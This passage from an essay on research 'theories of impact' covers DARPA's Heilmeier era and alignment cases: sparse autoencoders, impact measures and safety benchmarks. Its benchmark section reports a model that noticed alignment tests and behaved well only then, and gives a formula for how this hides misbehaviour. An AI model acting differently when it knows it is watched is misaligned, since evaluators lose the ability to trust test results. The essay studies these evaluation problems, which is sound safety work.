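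Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the founders of AI, confirmed much of this as a recipient of ARPA's money. He told Norberg (1991), in *An Interview with Allen Newell*, that in the 1960s his department described its plans to ARPA only in general terms, then spent the money as it thought right. It later began building a new computer with ARPA's money without asking.

But Newell also gave a reason for the missing proposals, one that Heilmeier left out. During the Vietnam War, ARPA had told the department to live on the money it already had and submit no proposals for two or three years. By the end, Newell said, "we actually forgot how to write proposals". In the early 1970s the department had to write one every year, with more justification than before. Norberg had also seen Licklider's 27-page critique of a proposal outline, sent to Newell apparently before Heilmeier arrived.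 So ARPA was already asking harder questions, although Heilmeier had more power to insist on answers.

### Licklider's message

Licklider began a long message to his contractors on Easter Sunday 1975 and sent it a few days later. He wrote that ARPA's new director was pressing him to redirect university AI research towards real defence problems. ARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI over ten years, but when asked what national defence had gained from it, most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing".

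Licklider thought that he and Heilmeier disagreed because they took different things for granted. Licklider found it obvious that computers able to understand speech would matter to the armed forces. Heilmeier wanted to know "who in DoD needs it" and who would put up some money for it now.

This test is narrower than the catechism, which allows for success that is decades away. Asking for a buyer today rules out anything whose users don't yet know they want it. Licklider opposed the new policy and may have made it sound harsher than it was, but Heilmeier's own account is similar. He cared about what the technology could do now, "not 20 years from now".

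While Licklider was still writing, the instructions became more specific. ARPA would redirect most of its AI research to test whether the field could meet real defence needs, and would ask other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to pay for more of the basic research. The AI budget wouldn't fall for the time being, but it would also have to cover applications.

Licklider accepted part of the criticism. He admitted that his office had always had weak connections with the rest of the Defense Department, and he proposed spending a much larger share of its money on getting new ideas into use. He thought this would be good for the science too, because it couldn't get along "playing so much to itself". He also reported that Heilmeier was bright, gave the office a lot of his time and took an active part in discussions. One colleague joked that the office was "slowly holding our own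 with George", but the two men were talking, so the questions had started the sort of conversation they were supposed to.

### Rewriting the proposals

In a 1975 draft letter, John McCarthy, director of the Stanford AI Lab, thanked Licklider for his detailed comments on a proposal. He said the lab would write a new introduction that non-scientists could understand and move most of the technical material to appendices. He added that his group leaders now understood what ARPA wanted, and that one of them said the comments had "restored his faith in the government".

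ARPA asked McCarthy, among other things, whether the proposal could leave out all mention of chess. He replied that a Russian researcher had called chess the fruit fly of AI. Elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but geneticists study the flies because they can keep a thousand of them in a bottle. McCarthy conceded that most chess programs had taught researchers little, because people built them to win games, but his lab was using chess to get better at matching human reasoning.

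That is a good answer to a question about relevance, because it explains why work on an easy problem should help with a harder one. A reviewer could have challenged this explanation, whereas deleting the word "chess" would have left the research the same and given the reviewer nothing to challenge. Most of the changes McCarthy promised were to the document. Similarly, most of the authors whom Nishi and colleagues followed didn't change their methods after an ethics flag. But this was one draft about one proposal, and the lab may have changed its research later.

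New wording can also lead to new work. Newell recalled that a programme manager offered Carnegie Mellon about $200,000, probably in 1972, to work on symbolic descriptions of computers. Newell asked a colleague whether they could present the colleague's existing research in a way that would justify the money. He found this "a little dicey", but the department hired a researcher to work on the subject, ran it as a project for a while, and built a good deal of later work on it, which nobody could have predicted from the proposal.

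### What happened to the programmes

In exchange for continued basic funding, researchers took on near-term problems, including Morse code and sonar. Heilmeier told DARPA's interviewer that he wanted a computer to work out who was tapping a Morse message as well as what it said. In sonar, recorders drew underwater sounds as wiggly lines on paper. Some Navy staff could spot a submarine in these lines, and Heilmeier wanted to automate this skill. He thought both groups were "reasonably successful". The work also gave him something useful to show Congress.

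The sonar work was probably HASP, a project led by Edward Feigenbaum that Licklider's office was already joining in April 1975. If so, Heilmeier's demands brought the project money and attention, but the idea predated them. His verdict is also hard to rely on because he had set the task himself, was speaking thirty years later and gave no figures. In the interview, he described a larger advance in finding submarines, which came from combining the signals of two distant groups of underwater sensors, and he didn't credit AI with it.

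Licklider also wanted computers to interpret photographs automatically. Before his office could start a programme on this, it had to argue that the idea was plausible. Meanwhile, Heilmeier pressed for practical uses of simpler work, such as sharpening and restoring images. This was a reasonable way to treat an uncertain idea, and it didn't end research on the subject, since DARPA was funding computer vision research at several laboratories ten years later.

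The speech programme had the clearest exams, but people disagree about whether it passed them. At the start, a committee led by Newell wrote about fifteen specific requirements, including the size of the vocabulary and how long the computer could take. Halfway through the five-year programme, a steering committee that included the researchers stopped work at a couple of the institutions, and at the end it visited each remaining group to test its system. According to Newell, two Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay II and Harpy, met the requirements. But Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier drastically cut funding for speech research when it failed to achieve its benchmarks.

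Newell had been closer to the tests, but he had also helped to set them and worked at the university that passed. He acknowledged a bitter dispute about the results. He gave Norberg two explanations for why the programme ended and couldn't choose between them. One was that Heilmeier had wanted to kill speech research from the beginning. The other was that a congressional staff member had blocked a programme to improve military software, so Heilmeier rescued it with half or more of the money meant for the next stage of speech research. Licklider's message makes the first explanation a little less likely, because Licklider wrote that Heilmeier had just come to favour speech systems, provided the military had a clear use for them.

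If the systems failed, the exams worked as intended. If they passed and Heilmeier needed the money for software, we can learn little about his questions from the decision. He might also have accepted that they passed but seen no military use for them, in which case he would have stopped a project he considered aimed at the wrong problem. The surviving accounts don't settle which happened.

Newell approved of the exams and thought that competition and a fixed deadline had improved the research. But when ARPA copied the format for automatic programming, which aimed to have computers write software, the programme failed. Newell thought this was partly because the participants wanted to continue what they were already doing and treated the programme as a way to fund it. The speech researchers, by contrast, had wanted to work on speech before anyone wrote the requirements.

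Computer networking did well under Heilmeier. Robert Kahn, who later ran the computing office, was working on radio and satellite links that would let ships, aircraft and moving troops use distant computers. Licklider reported in April 1975 that Heilmeier wasn't yet fully convinced by this kind of communication, but Roland and Shiman say that Kahn had no difficulty justifying his projects. It may have helped that he and Heilmeier had been graduate students together. Part of this work grew into the internet. The work already had a military purpose, so Heilmeier's questions didn't redirect it, and they didn't stop it.

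### Separating the questions from the budget

AI research at DARPA was under pressure before Heilmeier became director. In 1970 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from doing basic research. Congress repealed it the following year, but the department kept many of the policies it had adopted in response. Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office before Licklider's return, recalled that the office had to do more paperwork and development, and that it described AI to Congress in terms of its possible impact instead of its theory. Adjusted for inflation, DARPA's total funding fell steadily from 1970 to 1976.

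Roland and Shiman report that in the early 1970s the office as a whole spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied research. In the budget for 1980, the shares were 42% and 58%. If the total had stayed the same, this shift alone would have cut basic research by 30%. But the shift began before Heilmeier arrived, and the 1980 figures come from after he left. The figures also include networking and other work, so they don't show how much funding AI lost or how much of the loss was due to him.

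Some effects are easier to attribute to Heilmeier. He issued the instructions of April 1975 and set the Morse and sonar tasks. He also promoted a simulated Navy command centre for testing new software, and computers designed to run LISP, McCarthy's programming language for AI. Newell says that Heilmeier forced Licklider out, as do Roland and Shiman, though Licklider had already been thinking of returning to MIT that September.

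Heilmeier preferred to count the projects that changed, which is a better measure than the number that survived. But a simple count would give the same weight to a lab that removed the word "chess" from its proposal as to a lab that started reading sonar traces. Judging the questions would require knowing what each group did differently, what it would have done otherwise, and which was worth more, and neither Heilmeier nor his critics kept such a record.

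The questions had practical consequences in 1975. Researchers took on tasks they hadn't chosen, and their work shifted towards applications. Roland and Shiman write that by all accounts Heilmeier forced some positive reforms on AI research, although the researchers found them a "bitter pill". This one case shows that such questions can change research, but not how often they improve it. It also can't separate the effect of the questions from that of Heilmeier himself, who had firm views about AI and controlled the money.

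Much of the dispute was about which problem ARPA should pay researchers to solve. A researcher who wanted to understand reasoning could succeed completely without helping the Navy, and might not have seen this as a failure. Alignment researchers and their funders usually agree on the purpose of the work, so Heilmeier's experience is weaker evidence about whether questions can catch a project aimed at the wrong problem.

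When the interviewer asked about regrets, Heilmeier said he had been so focused on his "silver bullets" that he might have spent too little time on other things. He then brought up computer science, where people still had to make inventions and the work took longer.

### Would time-sharing have passed?

Licklider's office defended its record by citing ideas that AI research had helped produce and that programmers now used everywhere. One was time-sharing, which lets many people use a computer at once by switching quickly between them. Another was list processing, which stores information as chains of linked items that a program can lengthen or rearrange as it runs.

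Time-sharing would probably have passed the catechism. Its supporters could have explained that programmers handed in their work and waited for the results, that a shared computer would answer each of them almost immediately, and that the exam would be how many people could use it before it became too slow. It might have had more trouble with the demand for a military buyer, and the ARPANET, the agency's first computer network, almost certainly would have had trouble with it. Roland and Shiman write that the ARPANET's creators developed it without direct military support, "let alone demand", and that the armed services became involved once it began to prove useful.

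List processing is a harder case because nobody set out to invent it for its own sake. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw were writing programs to prove theorems in logic and play chess, and Newell said that the needs of this work led them to it. This was before ARPA began funding AI, but if they had needed Heilmeier's approval, they couldn't have promised him list processing. They could have proposed to find out whether a computer can reason by manipulating symbols, with a proof of a known theorem as the exam. A funder who counts new knowledge as a result might have accepted that, but one who wanted a buyer in the Defense Department would have refused.

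Licklider's office chose these examples after they had succeeded, so they don't show that ARPA was better off without questions. A fair comparison would also include the projects from the same years that led nowhere, and what the agency could have bought with that money.

### A vehicle that passed its exams

In the mid-1980s DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a driverless vehicle the size of a small truck. It was supposed to show what new research on computer vision and faster computers could do. DARPA scheduled a series of public demonstrations to test it.

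In the first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle had to follow about a kilometre of mostly straight, paved road, and was allowed to steer without its camera for up to a quarter of the way. DARPA had added this demonstration six months ahead of what was originally to be the first, so Martin Marietta bought most of the parts off the shelf. The vehicle passed, covering 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace, and using its camera to steer for 870 metres (86%) of the distance.

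But some of the laboratories whose vision research the vehicle was meant to carry didn't yet have contracts. MIT got one that August, and three others didn't get theirs until 1986. Martin Marietta could therefore pass the first test without their work. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) says the company pressed DARPA to define intermediate benchmarks, then found ways to meet them with as little new technology as possible. That may be slightly unfair, since the vehicle used an experimental laser scanner when it passed a harder test in November 1985, with a sharp curve and no blind driving.

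Passing a test on one stretch of road was also weak evidence of a general ability to drive. Roland and Shiman describe how shadows, dirt on the tarmac and the angle of the sun caused errors in the vision system, which could work differently from one test to the next. One road-following program assumed flat ground, while another handled hills but failed on curves.

DARPA wanted the project to bring new technology together, give researchers a vehicle for experiments, and put on demonstrations. The demonstrations came to dominate, partly because they helped keep Congress and the armed services interested. DARPA could have made them a harder test by requiring each one to use something from the vision laboratories, or by choosing a road the engineers hadn't seen.

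Heilmeier's demand for a buyer would probably have raised a different objection at the start. Gilliam reports that the Army had shown little desire for a driverless scouting vehicle, but that DARPA's staff believed the Army would want one after seeing it work.

Gilliam gives other causes besides the exams. Many of the university researchers preferred algorithms that were interesting in themselves, and these often failed in real vehicles. A 1984 law on government contracts also limited what DARPA's managers could discuss with potential contractors. Managers had previously settled informally what each side expected, often before anyone wrote a proposal. Now they had to rely more on written terms, which made it easier for a contractor to meet those terms without achieving what DARPA wanted.

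DARPA had divided the project into phases, which made it easier to drop Martin Marietta after the first one. The work continued mainly at Carnegie Mellon, where the same group did the research and built the vehicles. Gilliam thinks the pressure to get vision research into working vehicles may have been for the best, because it gave the Carnegie Mellon group a chance to prove itself.

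## Alignment projects whose purpose was checked: the record

Alignment researchers have never had a funder with Heilmeier's power over the whole field, but they do argue in public about the purpose of one another's work. Three of these arguments have lasted long enough to trace from a stated purpose to a later verdict. They concern sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into readable features; impact measures, which penalise an AI for large side effects; and benchmarks that score how safely a model behaves.

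### Nineteen theories of impact for interpretability

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda collected 19 arguments he had heard for why this research would make a catastrophe less likely. He worked at Anthropic then and later ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Some of the arguments describe direct uses, such as auditing a finished model before its release, and others describe less direct ones, such as helping rival developers trust one another. One entry is the question of whether anybody needs a theory of impact at all.

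When a small discussion group rated the arguments, speeding up other alignment research came first, detecting deception second and auditing a trained model third, though members disagreed most about auditing. Nanda warned that the ratings were off the cuff, and he had written the whole post in one to three hours. In a later review, he still thought it better to have many theories in mind than to work backward from a single fragile one.

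A long list of theories of impact protects well against being wrong about who will use the results. But theories that share an assumption can fail together, like the plans for different detectors that all depended on a developer heeding the warning. Most of Nanda's theories assume that interpretability methods describe the model accurately, and his list doesn't include a test of that assumption.

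### A critic who went through the list

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) disagreed with most of Nanda's entries. His main complaint was that people could probably achieve their goals for interpretability better without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a model being deceptive, he expected that the company would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

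Charbel-Raphaël also criticised enumerative safety, the idea of listing every feature in a model and looking for the dangerous ones. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise a gun. He called judging the danger of a feature "a mis-specified problem", because danger comes from how a whole system behaves. A team could label every feature correctly and still not know whether the model was safe to release.

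Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was. He thought alignment researchers did too much backchaining and too little forward-chaining. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also said that he didn't usually try to work backward from a theory of change. He wanted to apply interpretability to practical tasks, partly because he thought such a task "keeps you honest", since researchers who don't really understand the model will fail at it.

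Ryan Greenblatt's view was closer to the critic's. He thought mechanistic interpretability, which builds up an understanding of a model from its smallest parts, would have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. He estimated that a good enough explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 200,000 pages. Another reader, Abram Demski, thought that much of the critique amounted to saying existing work was unimpressive, and that the answer was to do better work.

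Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own claims one by one. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a realistic task with a purpose outside interpretability. He withdrew his claim that successful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish. He had also become more optimistic about the field, mainly because sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected. Soon afterward, sparse autoencoders disappointed the people working on them.

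### How sparse autoencoders work

A model's activations at one point in its calculation form a long list of numbers, x. Individual numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each may play a part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder approximates x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a direction, which researchers hope corresponds to one concept, and each f is the strength of that concept in the present text. Almost all the f's should be zero, so that a person can read off the few that are active. In a simple version, training minimises

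‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

where no f can be negative. The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is larger when more features are active or when they are stronger, and λ sets how much that matters.

Researchers could compare designs by how little error they left for a given number of active features. This was a clear exam of the kind Heilmeier wanted, but it did not measure whether the features matched concepts the model used or whether they were useful.

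### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, tried using sparse autoencoders to detect whether a user was asking a model for something harmful, a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. Some requests came with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests were designed to look harmful, such as those asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous question.

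The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which could use all of the model's activations at the chosen point, with a classifier that could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the probe to do well on familiar data but the other classifier to do better on new data, because having only a few meaningful features should make it less likely to rely on accidental cues. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

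The prediction was wrong. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A single feature wasn't enough to fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, the alternative did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on new data. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction, in place of x. These also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information needed for the task.

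The features did help the team find faults in its data. For example, the harmful and harmless requests were formatted differently, such as in whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned to detect that. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could also find such faults. They had wanted autoencoders to do better than other methods, and they tested autoencoder probes where data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. The autoencoder probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe repeatedly being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong competing method.

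### What the failure showed

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that the DeepMind test was aimed at the wrong claim. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that could be false even if the autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts. If he is right, the failure is better evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about this method.

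One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team hadn't changed its mind because of this one test alone. Autoencoders had also done badly at other tasks, such as making models forget things, and researchers kept finding defects in the features themselves. The successes were mostly on narrow or contrived problems. He thought it shouldn't have been so hard to find a good use for the method if it was as good as people had hoped.

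Marks also suggested a use that would not show up in a comparison with ordinary probes. Suppose a classifier that should identify people's professions has learned to rely on their gender. Researchers who already know this could remove the gender features by hand, even if they had no data that separated gender from profession. His experiment with this had seemed to work, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. He concluded that the task had been easier than it looked, but still thought the general argument was sound.

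A test of one link may therefore leave people arguing about which link it tested. The DeepMind team had at least written down a prediction that could fail, and its members agreed on what the result was, though not on how much to conclude from it. That is an advantage over the 2023 argument, in which both sides could read the same research without changing their minds.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provided more direct evidence about the shared link, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance in the data. A team could therefore get a respectable reconstruction score while missing more than 90% of the features it was looking for. Artificial data may be unlike a real model's activations, but a method that misses most of the known features needs other evidence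 that it can find unknown ones. Researchers have also found that autoencoders and several other interpretability methods can give plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### The change of direction

After the negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They suspected that the field had invested too much in the method, though they still thought it useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

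Later in 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team announced a broader change. It had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would choose problems by how much they mattered for making advanced AI go well. The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it spent much of the year on autoencoders and measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity. It had no way to say how low the reconstruction error needed to be, or what lowering it would let anyone do.

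The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. Researchers choose one by asking whether success at it would convince them they had made progress towards that goal. This is very close to comparing Heilmeier's question 8 with question 4.

The written theories of impact did little to reveal the problem. Interpretability researchers had had Nanda's 19 theories since 2022, and *Impact stories for model internals* describes a summer 2023 workshop session where they practised working out exactly what they were aiming for and why. Charbel-Raphaël raised the right general doubt in August 2023, before most of the work on autoencoders, but he mixed it with claims he later withdrew. The results that changed the team's plans came about a year and a half after his post, and the wider change of direction more than two years after.

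Shah, who co-authored the negative results, had recommended practical tasks in his reply to Charbel-Raphaël. So at least one senior person at Google DeepMind knew in 2023 what kind of test would show whether the work was useful, but by the team's own account it spent much of the following year improving a different measure. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because nobody could test autoencoders on a large model before training some. But a funder who had asked in 2023 for a practical task and a date might have shortened the delay.

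People still disagree about whether the new approach is better. Ngo repeated his objection that the most important discoveries rarely have a theory of change in advance. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if work has to beat simpler methods at a task, it will be kept because it improved the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that the field already has enough methods and should judge its findings by whether they lead to concrete decisions outside interpretability.

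*against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that, to support his general critique, Charbel-Raphaël would have to show that the research fails to help noticeably in the vast majority of plausible futures. Disappointing results from one method fall well short of showing that. Nanda himself still thinks interpretability is useful, and in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin he described it as something to combine with other safety techniques.

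### A grant for impact measures

Doubts about the purpose of impact measures arose at the same time as the funding for them. An impact measure is meant to make imperfectly specified goals less dangerous. If the AI is also penalized for changing the world a great deal, a badly specified goal might lead to small harms instead of large ones.

The difficulty is to define a large change. In 2018 Alex Turner proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the AI's ability to achieve other goals. Let Q_u(a) be how well the AI could achieve some goal u after taking action a. In simplified form, the penalty for the action is the average, over many goals, of

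|Q_u(a) − Q_u(doing nothing)|.

Suppose there are three other goals, and after doing nothing the AI could achieve each of them to a level of 0.5. The penalty is the average absolute change in these levels. If the AI paints one car pink, it uses up a little paint and one level falls to 0.49, so the penalty is about 0.003. If it uses all the matter it can reach to make pink cars, every level falls to 0 and the penalty is 0.5. If it takes control of the planet, every level might rise to 1, and the penalty is also 0.5. Using the absolute change penalizes gaining power as much as destroying things, even though nobody has told the AI which outcomes people dislike.

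The Long-Term Future Fund later gave Turner a grant. Oliver Habryka, who recommended it, wrote that he thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to lead to much progress on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and that other researchers he had spoken to agreed. He backed the grant because he thought highly of Turner's approach to research. He would have recommended a smaller grant or none if other people whose judgement he trusted had not been enthusiastic about the direction.

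His doubt didn't stop the money, but it changed how he assessed the grant, so the check was more than a ritual. It also prompted the researcher, Turner, to ask publicly for the reasons behind the pessimism and promise not to argue with the answers there. Turner distinguished between thinking that the problem was too hard and thinking that even a complete solution wouldn't be useful. If the second doubt is right, the project is mis-specified.

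Turner spent five minutes writing down the reasons he could think of himself. Several were of the second kind: they concerned adoption or relevance, and no improvement to the formula would answer them. A complete solution might not help anyone give an AI the right values. Companies under pressure might not use an impact measure that made their products slower or less capable. If people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first developer to remove the penalty could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

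Paul Christiano had questioned the threat model. He expected the world to go wrong gradually, as people relied on AI to manage changes they no longer understood. He thought limiting an AI's impact would help most in a different situation, where everybody had agreed not to transform the world with AI and was mainly worried about doing so by accident. He considered that situation coherent and worth planning for, but unlikely.

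### What the reviews of impact measures said

Readers of Turner's proposal had mostly discussed whether the measure would work. One doubted that an AI with the penalty could do anything useful, and noted that a penalty large enough to stop the AI from ever acting would meet nearly all of Turner's stated requirements. Another suggested that an AI might build a device to interfere with its own later actions, and so carry out a hundred-step plan to seize control without much penalty. These are good technical objections, but a designer who answered them all would still have to answer Christiano's.

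Turner reviewed his own proposal when LessWrong, the forum where he had published it, reviewed its posts from 2018. He wrote that he had communicated the main ideas badly and had spent much of the past year on a series of posts to correct this. He now described the penalty as a way to discourage a goal-directed AI from seeking power, which he thought was its worst tendency. Another reviewer read this as a negative review and, on balance, also advised against including the post in a collection of the year's best.

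Others were more positive. One wrote that Turner had taken the approach far beyond what they had thought possible, and that this had taught them to be less confident in their own opinions about alignment. Another said the work had clarified how AIs with different goals could seek the same resources.

If Habryka had refused the grant because he doubted the direction, the field might have lost some of this. The benefit people reported was a better understanding of power-seeking, not an impact measure that a developer had used, which counts in favour of Ngo's argument. But these reviewers judged the quality of the ideas, much as referees would. None of them could test whether the original purpose was sound, and Christiano's objection was still unanswered. A funder can identify a possible fault at the start and still not know years later whether the concern was correct.

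### Benchmarks that improve by themselves

A safety benchmark tests and scores a model on some kind of good behaviour. Its stated purpose is to show whether models are becoming safer, so that researchers can work on raising the score. This can fail if the score depends mostly on the model's general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared models' safety benchmark scores with their general capability and found that many of the benchmarks correlated closely with it.

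A correlation of 0.9 between capability and safety scores means that differences in capability account for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in safety scores between models. A researcher who improves such a score may only be speeding up something that companies were going to do anyway. That would be a flaw in the counterfactual part of the project's theory of impact. The benchmark may still measure the right thing, because a more capable model might really make fewer dangerous mistakes.

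A benchmark unrelated to capability might measure a real safety problem, or it might measure something trivial, such as how often a model apologises. The check needs only existing scores, but it catches only benchmarks that track capability. The invented deception classifier could pass it if its success at detecting requested lies were unrelated to the capability of the model it was reading.

A worse problem arises when capability lets a model recognise the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of ordinary situations but always behaves well when it realises that somebody is testing it. If it recognises half the tests, it will misbehave in 10% of them. A later model with exactly the same tendencies that recognises every test will score a perfect 0%. In general the measured rate is

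m × (1 − g),

where m is the rate of misbehaviour in situations the model doesn't recognise as tests and g is the share of tests it recognises. A falling score could mean that m has fallen or that g has risen, and the score alone can't tell a developer which.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of tests.

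The 8% may not be the true rate. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness, which would make the figure too low, and interfering with the activations could itself have caused odd behaviour. But the result was enough to show that the 0% was unreliable.

Here Anthropic's researchers used a surprising score and a test of one link to find the fault during the checks before release, much faster than in the autoencoder case. They had a specific rival explanation for the good result and a way to examine it. The original tests had worked for earlier models, so a theory of impact written when they were designed might have been correct at the time. A link can fail later because the models have changed, and a check done only at the start of a project would miss this.

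The case also lends some support to Nanda's list, since his discussion group had rated auditing a trained model highly as a theory of impact. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk on his team's new direction, Nanda added that simple steering of the activations had been more effective in this case than complex methods. The theory of impact was partly right about the use of interpretability, but researchers had put much of their effort into tools that weren't needed for that use.

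### Hidden failure

People who work on autoencoders, impact measures or benchmarks can get funding, citations and users without making AI any safer. Some people who advise AI safety projects call this "hidden failure". They argue that a project's impact is roughly its adoption multiplied by its effectiveness, so it needs both. It is easy to notice when nobody uses a result, but a lack of effectiveness can be almost invisible because even the users don't know whether the result is reducing the risk.

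A company that sells a useless product usually finds out when customers stop paying. Alignment researchers have no equivalent signal, particularly if they are trying to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Their funders and colleagues mostly see the same signs of success they do.

The argument is plausible, but the people who make it can't say how common hidden failure is, for the same reason that Kimball couldn't count the errors nobody corrected. The autoencoder case supports part of the argument, because the method was popular for years while its measured scores improved. The case also shows that researchers can sometimes uncover a hidden failure themselves if they choose a practical task and compare their method with a strong alternative. This works less well for impact measures, because nobody has the kind of AI that the measures are supposed to restrain.

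Researchers may have personal reasons not to check their projects' purpose. One longstanding sceptic of interpretability thanked Nanda for announcing his team's change of direction, because "most people pivot quietly." If so, other researchers will keep starting projects that more experienced people have already given up on. The sceptic also thought that the field had deferred too much to a few admired researchers, and that the outcome had been foreseeable. An outcome is easier to call foreseeable afterwards, but the sceptic had left interpretability out of a published list of safety problems years earlier.

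### Ngo on excuses and accountability

Ngo (2026), who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that people there used theories of impact to justify work that mainly made AI more capable. He writes that the future could go in so many ways that anyone who wants to do a piece of research can find a scenario in which it helps.

One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers its leader describing it as alignment research, on the grounds that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. According to Ngo, the project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into AI development. The original theory might have been true, since looking things up could make a model more accurate, but it left out the effect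 on investment, which turned out to matter most.

Ngo also examines a later defence of this kind of work. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. He later argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo tests this claim against OpenAI's published results, in which raters preferred a model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times its size that had learned only from examples. Beth Barnes, another researcher, objected that the smaller model had been trained to please those same raters, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Ngo accepted that this was plausible but didn't think it changed his point much.

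This exchange is the sort of check that a theory of impact makes possible. Christiano had written down a link clearly enough for someone to compare it with data, and Ngo gives him some credit for that. But the exchange took place years after the decision, too late to affect the project.

Ngo's account relies heavily on his memory and his reading of other people's motives, and he has withdrawn one claim, about an influential OpenAI paper, after readers gave him more evidence. While writing, he found that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. If other people did the same, outside critics will have caught fewer bad projects than they could have, because even people who agreed with them had reasons to keep quiet.

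His remedy is for individuals to publicly state the cruxes of their decisions, meaning the beliefs that would change the decision if false, and to say when a crux has failed or when they have changed their cruxes. The DeepMind team did something similar when it predicted that autoencoder features would work better on new data and then reported that they didn't.

However, Ngo wouldn't want a funder to build this into a theory-of-impact form. He distrusts plans that work backward from large effects on the world, and prefers research aimed at deep scientific understanding and carried out by people of integrity. That preference could protect researchers from some self-serving arguments about impact. But it would be hard to use to find mis-specified projects, because honest people can gain a deep understanding of something that has no bearing on the problem they hoped to solve. Sparse autoencoders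 began as an attempt at deep understanding, and researchers discovered the trouble by testing them on something practical.

### The projects that never started

In all these cases, the work had already begun, and the researchers and their critics had written about it. If a team fills in a theory of impact, finds a step that doesn't hold and drops the idea before starting work, nobody publishes anything. The public record therefore makes written checks look less effective than they are.

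Known cases of mis-specified projects don't show how well written checks work unless somebody also knows how many projects people considered. Suppose researchers think of 100 mis-specified projects, and written checks stop 60 of them. The other 40 go ahead, and critics or experiments publicly expose a quarter of those, which makes 10 known cases. If the checks had stopped none, all 100 would have gone ahead, and critics or experiments would have exposed 25. In both situations, a critic or an experiment caught every known case and a written check caught none, even though the checks stopped 60% of the bad projects in the first.

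The record also lacks information about sound projects that a check wrongly stopped. Turner's work on impact measures survived a sceptical assessment, and some reviewers were later glad that it had. A similar researcher whose assessor found no enthusiastic colleagues might have given up, leaving no work to review.

Funders are in the best position to fill this gap, because they see proposals before the work begins. A fund could record why it rejected each application, which ones it asked people to change, and what the applicants did next. Applicants often can't supply this information because many get no feedback, including most of Coefficient Giving's first-stage applicants.

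Researchers also have little reason to report projects they decided against. One commenter on Ngo's post, from the research group ACS, said the group met in early 2023 and discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group decided not to publish or pursue these ideas because they would have made AI more capable, and went on with its theoretical work. It then struggled to keep staff and raise money, whereas it might have become rich and well known if it had pursued them. The commenter concluded that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." The group's decision became public only because he mentioned it in a discussion more than three years later.
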